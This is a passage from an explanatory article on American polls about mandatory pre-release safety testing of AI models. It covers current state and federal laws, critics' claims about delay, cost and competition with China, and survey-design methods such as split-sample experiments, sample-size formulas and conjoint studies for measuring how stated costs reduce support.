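# How cost, speed and competition with China affect public support for mandatory AI safety testing

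## What testing mandates require and what opponents say they would cost

A testing mandate legally requires developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to test their most powerful models for dangers, usually before release. A model is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they favor such a requirement. Opponents respond that most of the poll questions mention no drawbacks, and that people might reconsider if testing delayed models, made them more expensive, or let a Chinese model come first. Pollsters can check this by including those drawbacks in the question. Interpreting the results requires knowing what the policy is and how many people favor it when the question mentions no drawbacks.

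### Who must test, and for what

A testing mandate has to specify which companies it covers, which dangers they must test for, what they can't do before testing, and who judges the results. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes one version, a bill in Congress, in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. The bill would require companies building the most powerful systems, but not small developers, to run their own safety tests before releasing a system to the public. These would include tests of whether "bad actors" could turn the system into a weapon.

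These proposals address rare but very large dangers. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) asked voters about a Massachusetts proposal that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, large cyberattacks, and other events that could kill many people or do at least $1 billion in damage. It would not cover a chatbot that gives a teenager bad advice. Voters seem to have a wider idea of what a safety test is for. In May 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*. It found that 87% of voters wanted evaluations of how AI systems affect children and families, almost the same share as wanted evaluations for national security (88%). People who tell pollsters they support AI safety testing may therefore have a different test in mind from the one in the bill.

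Proposals also differ over whether the company, an outside auditor or the government does the checking. Another issue is what happens when a model fails. Andrew Doris, policy director at the Secure AI Project, told the Boston public broadcaster GBH in July that none of the state bills yet lets an official block unsafe conduct, and that he thinks one should.

Mandatory testing is easily confused with weaker arrangements. A duty to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out how it will handle serious risks, is not a duty to test, although the document may promise tests. An audit after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model off the market. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, asked about such audits separately from testing in advance, and 78% of respondents favored letting the government audit AI programs "already in use" and make companies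 fix what it finds. Under voluntary testing, a company may refuse to let outsiders examine its model.

### American law in late 2026

State laws come close to mandating testing but do not quite do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 goes further. From 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large developers, though these do not delay any particular release. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law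 firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) observes that the federal proposals differ on whether review before release should be voluntary or required, and on whether states should keep their authority while federal rules are developed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) lists three major proposals, none of them law as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a testing mandate in the strict sense, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion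 draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

Federal testing of AI models is officially voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has agreements with several major companies to test their most advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

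On September 29, President Donald Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, but for now the companies offer them in place of new federal rules.

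### What opponents predict

Opponents make three predictions about what a mandate would do, and each could turn out true or false.

The simplest objection to mandatory testing is that it delays a model's release, so users go without its benefits in the meantime. Trump holds a broad form of this view. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him saying, on the day of the accord, "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. He was speaking of limits on AI in general, not of testing in particular. The best-known reply came from Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's own National Economic Council, who said in the spring that AI systems should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". By comparing AI with drugs reviewed by the Food and Drug Administration, Hassett concedes the delay but treats it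 as necessary for knowing that the product is safe. How much users lose depends on the length of the wait, and the comparison is risky for supporters because drug trials take years, while the June executive order refers to 30 days.

Opponents' second prediction is that mandates would raise costs and reduce jobs. In an AIPI question about cybersecurity rules for AI developers, unnamed critics warn of "costly compliance requirements". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued in 2024 that SB 1047, a California bill that included testing duties, would burden startups. The governor vetoed the bill. If rules make AI development more expensive, firms may invest less, build less and hire fewer people. That matters to the administration, which has put AI at the center of its economic agenda as a source of investment and jobs, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely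 Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

Supporters reply that having no process also causes harm. Doris told GBH that the government, caught unprepared, was "reaching for tools that are not fit for purpose", and he asked for a lawful procedure that would produce "calibrated interventions". The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models a month earlier shows how imprecise an improvised measure can be. The concern about startups also applies less to a law like New York's, which has a $500 million revenue threshold, though large firms might still pass their expenses on to customers.

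David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, is the clearest spokesman for the China objection. In June 2026 he told Fox Business that with "an FDA for AI" the United States "could lose this AI race to China". *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) presents this remark alongside Hassett's proposal from a month earlier. The objection holds only if testing slows American companies by more than a trivial amount and Chinese companies do not slow down to match.

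Supporters tend to respond with national security arguments of their own, which is sensible politics because most Americans want to stay ahead of China. In AIPI's wording of their case, testing would "stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology". Trump unintentionally gave them another argument on September 29, when he said "We're leading by a lot" as a reason not to hold the industry back. Supporters can reply that a month of testing would endanger a large lead less than a small one.

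### Support before anyone mentions a price

Measuring how much these predictions change public support requires a baseline from questions that don't mention them. Two polls from the summer of 2026 come close to providing one.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the cleaner of the two, a national survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. Respondents were asked, "To what extent do you support or oppose each of the following AI regulations?" Of these adults, 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, 53% of them strongly. The same share supported "Requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for those systems. Neither item mentioned delay, expense or China. Support was lower, at 80%, for letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk, although that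 item didn't mention a cost either. People liked the stronger power somewhat less, so a fair test of how cost affects support has to keep the policy the same.

MassINC Polling Group surveyed 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts between June 23 and July 1. It asked whether they would support requiring the largest AI companies to "assess catastrophic risks", publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Attorney General, with "penalties for failing to comply". Three-quarters said yes (51% strongly), 13% said no and 12% had no opinion. The question did not mention compliance costs, slower development or competition with China. The penalties it mentioned would apply only to companies that broke the law, and its billion-dollar figure referred to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

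Before respondents reached this item, however, they had already been asked about a slowdown and had just read about nuclear and biological dangers. The pollsters had asked which was the greater concern, that safety rules "will slow down useful innovation" or that AI without rules could create serious risks. The risks were the greater concern for 78%, and the slowdown for 11%. Anthropic, which supports regulation, paid for the survey. A requirement closer to testing itself, that companies "Regularly check whether their AI systems could cause very serious harm", had 85% support. Of the nine duties on the list, a fine of up to $1 million per violation had the least support, at 77%.

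Much of the gap between 89% and 75% comes from how the polls treated undecided people. Verasight's published answers add up to 100% with no one undecided, whereas the Massachusetts voters could say that they did not know. Without the 12% who did, support for the Massachusetts proposal is 85%. The YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found similar support, with 82% of voters for the White House's plan to vet AI systems, 4% against and 14% neutral, although the institute's article paraphrases the question instead of printing it. A reasonable baseline for support is therefore between three-quarters and nine-tenths, depending on the exact duty and on whether people may decline to answer.

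Two other prominent surveys are poor starting points. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a large survey of battleground voters who favored a government-designed safety test. The survey appears to be part of the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), a series with 19,564 respondents in 11 competitive states and 28 House districts. The Program informs people about each proposal and has them deliberate before answering, so its figures measure considered opinion rather than first reactions. Quinnipiac University's September poll found that a vast majority supported independent safety benchmarks, but Claims Journal describes that support as being for benchmarks combined with a slowdown.

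### Four ways to put the question

Pollsters bring a cost into a question, or keep it out, in different ways. The invented examples below all concern the same mandate.

- A *bare question* asks whether people support a measure and mentions no cost. "Do you support or oppose a law requiring AI companies to have outside experts test their most powerful models before release?"
- A *stated tradeoff* tells people to take a cost as given. "Do you support or oppose such a law, even if it means that new models come out six months later?"
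- An *opposing argument* reports that critics expect a cost. "Critics say such a law would delay new models by six months. Do you support or oppose it?"
- A *forced choice* makes people pick between two policies or goals. "Which would you prefer: a law requiring these tests, or letting each company decide whether to test?"

The two middle examples present the six months differently. In one, it is part of the opponents' argument, so a respondent who thinks that critics of regulation always exaggerate can disbelieve it and still support the law without giving anything up. In the other, it is a stated tradeoff, so respondents who support the law have to accept the six months too, unless they reject the premise, as some surely do.

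Offering respondents an alternative can lower support for a mandate, even when the question mentions no drawbacks. When AIPI asked likely voters to choose between required and voluntary government review of advanced models, 65% chose required review, 22% chose voluntary review, and the rest were unsure. *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), published by The Hill in May, reports a poll of Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that added a third option, release with no testing. In that poll, 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing. AIPI's 65% is well below Verasight's 89%, but AIPI's question did not mention delay, expense or China. Some of the people who chose voluntary review might well have supported a mandate if it had been the only option.

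## How to measure the support that a stated cost removes

Because support varies so much even between questions that mention no cost, a pollster who wants to know how much support a cost removes has to add the cost and leave everything else alone. *Erosion* is the fall in support, in percentage points, when a pollster adds a cost to an otherwise identical question:

erosion = support on the bare question − support on the same question with the cost added

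Suppose that 70% of people support a testing mandate when the question mentions no drawback, and 60% support it "even if it means that new models come out six months later". Erosion is then 10 points. This is a net figure, since 12 people in every hundred might stop supporting the mandate when they hear about the delay, while two others start supporting it because they want AI to arrive more slowly. Support for testing also has no single erosion figure, because erosion depends on the stated cost and how the question words it. A two-year delay, for example, would probably remove more support than a six-month delay.

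### Two random halves

A person who has heard about the delay can't then answer the bare question as if they hadn't, so a split-sample experiment puts the two versions to different people. The pollster asks a randomly chosen half of the sample the bare question and the other half the version that mentions the delay. Random assignment makes the halves alike on average in age, party, trust in technology companies and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure, so any difference in support beyond chance comes from the added words.

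The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did much to establish this method. Their 1977 paper, *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, resumed research that had flourished in the 1940s and then lapsed. One of their later series of experiments is close to the AI case because it concerns a popular safety law and an objection to it. Interviewers asked some people whether they would favor a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun, and asked others whether they would favor the law or thought it "would interfere too much with the right of citizens to own guns".

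*Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports five such gun experiments from 1975 to 1979. The counterargument lowered support by 0.7 to 8.2 points among people who gave an opinion. In four similar experiments on compulsory union membership, it lowered support by 5.9 to 12.4 points. These experiments tested opposing arguments rather than stated tradeoffs.

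A stated tradeoff can remove far more support. Pew Research Center's *Public Struggles with Possible War in Iraq* (2003) reports two versions of a question from the same January survey. Of 611 people, 68% favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% of another 607 people were in favor. Pew doesn't say whether it assigned the versions at random, but the nearly equal group sizes suggest that it did. If so, the added words reduced support by 25 points. Thousands of casualties are far worse than a delayed chatbot, so this result doesn't show how much support an AI policy would lose.

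The two versions have to match in every other respect, but pollsters often change something else too. In December 2002, ABC News and The Washington Post found 62% support for military action in Iraq but only 30% for an invasion with ground troops "even if" it meant significant casualties. The second question added casualties, but it also replaced "military action" with an invasion, so the 32-point gap doesn't measure the effect of casualties alone. A poll about AI would have the same problem if it asked about "independent testing" in one version and "government approval, even if it slows development" in the other.

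Adding "or oppose" to a question may lower measured support, even though the words give no argument against the policy. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) describes a Schuman and Presser experiment on a law that would make people lower their heating in a fuel shortage. Support was 38.3% when the question left out "or do you oppose such a law?" and 29.4% when it ended with those words. Most other tests have found smaller effects. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* (Liu and Cho, 2016) compared four formats on 16 questions and found significantly different answers on only one. The risk is therefore modest, but pollsters can easily avoid it by writing "support or oppose" in both versions.

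Comparing random halves of a sample can't show which version of a question better measures what people think. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that such experiments test whether answers are consistent, not whether they are valid. Calling the 70% in the invented example inflated and the 60% genuine would be a mistake, because voters in a real campaign might hear a lot about delay or nothing about it.

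### Where other designs go wrong

The most common shortcut is to compare a question that states no cost in one poll with a question that states a cost in another, and treat the difference in support as the effect of the cost. The Iraq polls show how misleading this can be. Pew Research Center lists eight polls from January 2003 whose main questions didn't mention casualties or any other cost, and support ranged from 52% to 68%. Comparing the highest with the lowest would suggest that a cost had removed 16 points of support, although neither question stated one. Support can also change between polling dates. ABC News and The Washington Post asked an identical question in December and again in January, and support fell from 62% to 57%.

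Another shortcut is to ask only one question and assume that a cost would not change the minds of people who "strongly" support the policy, such as the 53% of adults in Verasight's survey who strongly support independent review. Krosnick and Schuman's 27 experiments give little reason to assume this, though most had nothing to do with costs. The experiments varied the wording, order or format of questions. Krosnick and Schuman expected people who felt strongly, cared a lot or were certain to change their answers less than others. The difference was in that direction in 15 of 31 tests and in the opposite direction in 16. The exception was offering a middle answer, which attracted mainly people with weaker views.

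**Before-and-after questions.** Here the pollster asks everyone the bare question, tells them about the cost, and asks again. By then the respondents have committed themselves. Some repeat their first answer in order to look consistent, which hides erosion. Others guess that the pollster wants the new information to change their minds, and oblige, which exaggerates it. The measured change is therefore a sum:

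change = effect of the cost + effect of having answered before + anything else that shifted between the questions

When everybody answers in the same order, the pollster can't separate these parts.

Researchers disagree about how much asking people twice biases the results. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs in six studies and found little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reported six experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 people in all. Effects were smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons when people answered twice. In one sample, for example, Americans' preference for spending on "assistance to the poor" over spending on "welfare" shrank from 20 points to 16 on a 100-point scale.

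Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking each person twice in most research, because it removes so much random noise. Detecting a modest effect might take about 1,000 people who answer once, but only 200 to 600 who answer twice. Their advice assumes that the design includes a randomized comparison, which ordinary polls tend to lack. A pollster can add one by randomly assigning half the sample to answer the question without the cost first and the other half to answer the version with the cost first.

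Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that, with this safeguard, combining both rounds gives the true effect plus half of the *carryover gap*, the difference between the two versions' effects on the answer that follows. The first-round answers alone form an ordinary split-sample experiment, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose stating the cost truly lowers support by 10 points, from 70% to 60% in the first round. People who saw the cost first still have it in mind when they reach the bare question, so only 66% of them support the mandate there, while those who saw the bare question first carry nothing over. The second round then shows 66% and 60%, a difference of 6 points, and averaging the two rounds gives an estimate of 8. Researchers often test for carryover before combining the rounds, but Liu and Zhang show that this statistical test easily misses a carryover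 gap large enough to matter.

Some pollsters skip the second measurement and ask whether a fact makes people "more or less likely" to support something. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that such questions exaggerate how much information changes attitudes, partly because people use them to state their overall opinion. For example, a firm opponent of AI regulation may answer that a six-month delay makes him less likely to support testing, even though he would have opposed it without the delay.

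In a forced-choice question, the share of people who pick a mandate depends on the alternative. For example, 60% might prefer a mandate to "letting each company decide" and 80% might prefer it to "banning all powerful models", even if nobody has changed their mind about the mandate. Kalton and Schuman note that a substantive alternative can introduce new issues and so change the choice itself. Gallup's question that sets AI safety rules against faster development has this form, so its result can't be subtracted from the result of a support-or-oppose question.

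The format of a question can change people's answers even when the issue stays the same. In four experiments that Krosnick and Schuman describe, some people were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and others had to choose between the two causes. The share who blamed individuals was 12 to 24 percentage points higher in the agree-or-disagree version, presumably because some respondents tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out.

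In a **conjoint experiment**, people see two policy packages side by side and choose one. Researchers randomly vary features such as who does the testing, how large the fines are, and how long a release has to wait. They then average over all the packages to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people choose a package. If people choose packages with a six-month delay 45% of the time and packages with no delay 55% of the time, the delay lowers that chance by 10 percentage points.

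Respondents in a conjoint experiment must reject one package in each pair, even if they would vote for both. The average package therefore wins half the time however much the public likes or dislikes the options, and a low win rate doesn't mean that support has eroded. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) also asked people in seven countries to rate each package, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale. Conjoint experiments are good at showing whether people mind a delay more than, say, weak enforcement, but they don't show what share of the public supports a law.

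### How many people a poll needs

Chance differences between the halves put a limit on what a split-sample experiment can detect. Let p₁ be support on the bare question, p₂ support with the cost added, and n the number of people who get each version. The 95% margin of error for erosion is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 500 people per version and support of 70% and 60%, the margin of error for erosion is 1.96 × √(0.21/500 + 0.24/500), or about 6 points. Erosion is therefore 10 points, give or take 6, so the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 16. The margin of about 3 points that pollsters usually print for a sample of 1,000 applies to a single percentage from the whole sample, and readers who apply it to erosion will think the result is about twice as precise as it is.

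A pollster planning a survey asks the reverse question: how many people would it take to notice a fall of a given size? The usual standard is 80% *power*, meaning that if the fall is real, a survey of this size has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant one. The number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 70% to 65%, n is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 people per version and 2,740 in all. A fall from 70% to 60% would require about 350 per version. Because the formula squares the fall, halving it roughly quadruples the required sample.

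Small samples may explain some of the variation in the gun experiments' results. The effect was 0.7 points in an August 1978 survey of 530 people and 8.2 points in a survey of 1,398 people that fall. The August figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Comparing groups takes even more people. Suppose a pollster wants to know whether erosion is 5 points larger among Republicans than among Democrats, and each party makes up half the sample. Each party's erosion is estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error). The variance of the difference between the parties is the sum of their two variances, so it doubles again. The survey therefore needs about four times as many people, or roughly 5,500 per version and 11,000 in all. A survey of 1,000 people in total has 80% power only if the parties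 differ by about 17 points or more. If a news story reports from one ordinary poll that a cost "moved Republicans but not Democrats", the difference is probably noise unless it is very large.

These formulas assume a simple random sample. Most polls weight their answers to match the population, which usually widens the margins of error and raises the number of respondents needed.

### Where the lost support goes

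A fall in support can mean that people have turned against a policy or that they are no longer sure about it. In the invented figures below, support falls by 10 points in both cases.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 70% | 20% | 10% | 78% |
| Cost added, supporters become unsure | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
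| Cost added, supporters become opponents | 60% | 30% | 10% | 67% |

Supporters still outnumber opponents by three to one if those who drop their support become unsure, but by two to one if they become opponents. These outcomes look identical when a pollster publishes only the support figure. Excluding the undecided is also misleading, because the same 10-point loss of support appears in the last column as 3 points when supporters become unsure and 11 when they become opponents.

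In the Iraq survey, nearly all the lost supporters became opponents. Support fell by 25 points, opposition rose from 25% to 48%, and the share answering "don't know" rose only from 7% to 9%. People probably found it easy to decide what they thought about thousands of casualties. A slower release schedule for AI models is more obscure, so more people might be unsure about it.

Many more people say they are unsure when a poll gives them that option. Kalton and Schuman cite experiments in which first asking people whether they had an opinion typically raised the "don't know" share by 20 to 25 points. They also describe questions about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have known about. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion, but no more than 10% did when the interviewer offered "no opinion" as an answer. Few people have followed the debate over AI testing bills, so some of the baseline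 support may come from people who would choose "no opinion" if it were offered. The versions of a question with and without the stated cost should offer "not sure" in the same way, or the difference in support will partly reflect the difference in answer options.

### When support does not fall

When a pollster adds a cost to the question and support for a mandate doesn't change, one of three possible reasons is that the public is willing to accept the cost.

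- People may *accept* the cost. They believe that testing would delay new models, they would rather have the models sooner, and they want the tests anyway.
- They may *disbelieve* it. They think that the tests would take a weekend, or that companies always complain about rules.
- They may *not see it as a cost*. Someone who thinks that AI is moving too fast would count a six-month delay as a point in the law's favor.

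Only supporters who expect testing to cause delays, and who dislike those delays, are evidence against the charge that people support testing because they don't have to give anything up for it. Support from people who don't expect delays could collapse if the delays turned out to be real. People who welcome a delay may be very firm supporters, but their answers don't show how much they would give up for safety, because nobody has asked them to give up anything they value. To find out, the pollster would have to ask about a drawback they do mind, perhaps higher bills or lost jobs.

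Two follow-up questions help tell these people apart: "How likely is it that this law would delay new models by six months?" and "Would such a delay be good, bad or neither?" Those who answer "likely" and "bad" but still support the law accept the delay. Pollsters should ask these questions after the main one so that they don't influence the answers to it. Even then, some supporters may call a delay unlikely because they already like the law, in which case the answers will understate how many supporters would have accepted one.

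A better check on disbelief is to split the sample into three groups. One group gets the bare question, another also reads critics' argument that testing would cause a six-month delay, and the third is told of the same delay as a fact. If support holds up against the critics' argument but drops when the delay is stated as fact, many people probably didn't believe the critics. If it holds up in both cases, disbelief is a less likely explanation for the steady support.

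Some respondents won't have read the added words. Jordan and colleagues excluded 681 people, about one in eight, from one of their online samples for failing at least two of six checks on the quality of their answers. If an eighth of a sample overlooks the cost, the survey will measure a true 10-point drop in support as slightly less than 9 points.

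## Slower development

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of American adults whether the government should prioritize AI rules or faster AI development. Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to keep the United States ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly". Another 9% wanted it to prioritize "developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible", even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

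This is a forced choice, and each option has a stated drawback. People who wanted faster AI and unchanged rules had no suitable option, and some of them may have said they were unsure.

### What the 80% measures

Gallup reported no version of the question without the slowdown, so its survey can't show whether the slowdown reduced support. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The 17-point gap between that figure and the 80% support with the slowdown doesn't measure the slowdown's effect, because a person can want faster AI with fewer rules and still want some rules. Only 3% did not agree that there should be any, so at least two-thirds of the people who chose speed wanted some regulation too.

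The wording also makes the cautious option easy to pick. Someone who opposes any new testing requirement could still choose to "maintain" rules, since that means leaving things as they are. Vigers and Lall note that the poll didn't cover which rules people wanted to keep, and in the spring of 2025 there was no federal testing mandate to maintain. The option also mentions data security, which many people will take to mean preventing stolen passwords and leaked medical records. Someone who cares only about those gives the same answer as someone who fears AI-designed weapons.

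In the same survey, Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, but it mentioned no trade-off and didn't ask whether people would wait for the tests to finish. 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company (people could evidently choose more than one). Since 80% preferred rules to speed, at least about half of adults both held that preference and wanted independent experts to run tests.

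Gallup does not appear to have repeated the question. It surveyed 3,152 adults for the same partner in June 2026, but its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers AI use, trust, training and jobs and gives no new figure on rules and speed. It does report that trust in AI stayed low and that optimism about its economic effects declined, neither of which would increase support for faster development. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that voters generally supported safety and data-security rules even if the rules slowed development.

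### Caution against speed in other polls

Other pollsters have offered similar choices in quite different words. In May 2025, the Harris Poll asked 2,123 adults how companies should develop AI, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports the two options. Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December what the top priority should be for American policy on AI development. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May which aim should come first in regulation.

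| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris, May 2025 | Go slowly and "get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs" | Go quickly "to speed breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes along the way" | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% to 19% |
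| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting public interests | Promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |

Of the three questions, the Axios Harris question involves the most painful sacrifice, because most people would be sorry to lose a breakthrough. But the fast option is also unattractive, since anyone who chooses it has to accept mistakes. In the cautious option, companies go slowly and get it right, whereas a model that goes through real testing could be released late and still be dangerous. The question is also about how companies should behave, so even someone who opposes all AI regulation could agree that they should take their time.

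Axios Harris found less support for caution than Gallup did that same spring. The Harris figures add up to 100%, with no unsure respondents. Leaving out Gallup's unsure respondents too widens the gap, with caution favored 90% to 10% in Gallup and 77% to 23% in Axios Harris. Delayed "breakthroughs" may bother people more than capabilities that develop "more slowly", but this is only a guess because the questions differ in so many other ways.

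Neither option in Fox's December question contains the word "slow". Fox's own article on the poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), treats "careful" as meaning slow, which is a natural reading, but a careful company might also be fast. The rapid option also mentioned China, so the question doesn't isolate views on speed. Nor did the question specify who should be careful. In the same poll, 28% of voters trusted the tech industry most to regulate AI and 11% thought that nobody should regulate it. Since 80% chose careful development, these groups must overlap, and roughly a fifth of all voters, or more, wanted careful development but didn't choose the government to regulate AI.

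Fox's May question did not mention delay, at least as the network's article describes it. The result shows that voters rank protection above innovation as an aim of regulation, but not that they would give up any innovation to get protection.

Fox's two questions were worded very differently, yet both split voters 80% to 19%. One explanation is that voters saw both as a choice between caution and haste. If so, these polls measure that general attitude well but are a poor guide to what voters would give up for any particular policy.

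Some surveys treat slower AI development as something people may want for its own sake. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Because the institute combined slowness and regulation in one option, the first result doesn't show which of the two supporters wanted and which they would only tolerate.

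Only a few of these questions mention testing. The Searchlight Institute, a center-left think tank, found that 62% favored continued AI progress with required safety testing, an option that did not require respondents to give up progress. When AIPI summarized officials' arguments on both sides and asked likely voters to choose, 69% wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models before release, and 19% wanted it to avoid new review requirements and help companies develop AI quickly. AIPI did not say how long a review would take, so respondents could have assumed a week or a year.

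### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment has the randomization that these polls lack. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries (Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States), 14,239 people in all. The survey covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. For each area, people first read a short passage about the benefits and risks of AI there. They then saw three pairs of invented proposals for regulating it, with three features that varied at random:

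- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Each person judged nine pairs, for a total of 256,302 proposals.

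Proposals for safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. Since one proposal in every pair has to win, the split was about 56% to 44%. This gap was roughly four times the gap between government and company rules, or between international and national ones.

The 12 points understate how people answered when the two goals competed directly. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey platform ruled out pairs of identical proposals but allowed pairs that shared a purpose, and in three pairs out of seven both proposals did. The purpose could not decide those contests, so safety proposals won half of them by definition. If w is the share that safety won when it faced innovation, then

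0.56 = (3/7 × 0.50) + (4/7 × w)

and w is about 0.60. Safety beat innovation in roughly six direct contests out of ten.

That result is much closer than 80% to 9%, for several plausible reasons. The experiment's innovation proposals were attractive because they included neither reduced rules nor "mistakes along the way". The proposals also varied in two other features, so some people who preferred safety will have rejected a safety proposal because they didn't want technology firms to write it. Finally, many respondents did not read closely, and careless answers pull every comparison toward a tie. About 39% failed a rather demanding attention check, and Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among the 8,631 people who passed.

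The proposal on the left of the screen won 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal about as much as promising safety did. Random assignment keeps this preference from biasing the comparison between safety and innovation, but the preference suggests that many people had no firm view about the proposals.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. The difference was not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072) and, according to the study's supplement, also fell just short of significance in India. Both differences become significant when Lundgren and Tallberg drop the survey weights. Weighting matters a lot in India because only about 5% of the sample had little education and some respondents count as much as 17 times. The American weights never exceed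 1.9, so the American result doesn't depend on a few respondents.

The experiment didn't directly test how people respond to delay, because none of its proposals included one, and "innovation" can mean more inventions, better ones or earlier ones. The safety proposals also didn't involve any loss of innovation, so people who believe that good rules help inventors could choose safety without thinking they had given anything up. The experiment therefore measures which goal people rank higher, not how much of one they would trade for the other.

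The study also asked about laws on scheduling software, police cameras and autonomous weapons, which differ greatly from a requirement to test a general-purpose model before release. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas, which is some reason to expect it to hold for model testing too. Researchers could check this by adding a release delay of zero, one or six months to the same design as a fourth feature.

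### Whether people mind a slowdown

Even a well-worded question about delaying AI development reveals little about people who would welcome a delay. The argument that most Americans would welcome one is as follows.

1. Accepting a price shows willingness to pay only if you dislike the price.
2. People who think that AI is developing too fast don't dislike slower development.
3. Most Americans think that AI is developing too fast.
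4. So for most Americans, a question like Gallup's contains no price, and the large majorities for rules don't show that the public would pay for safety.

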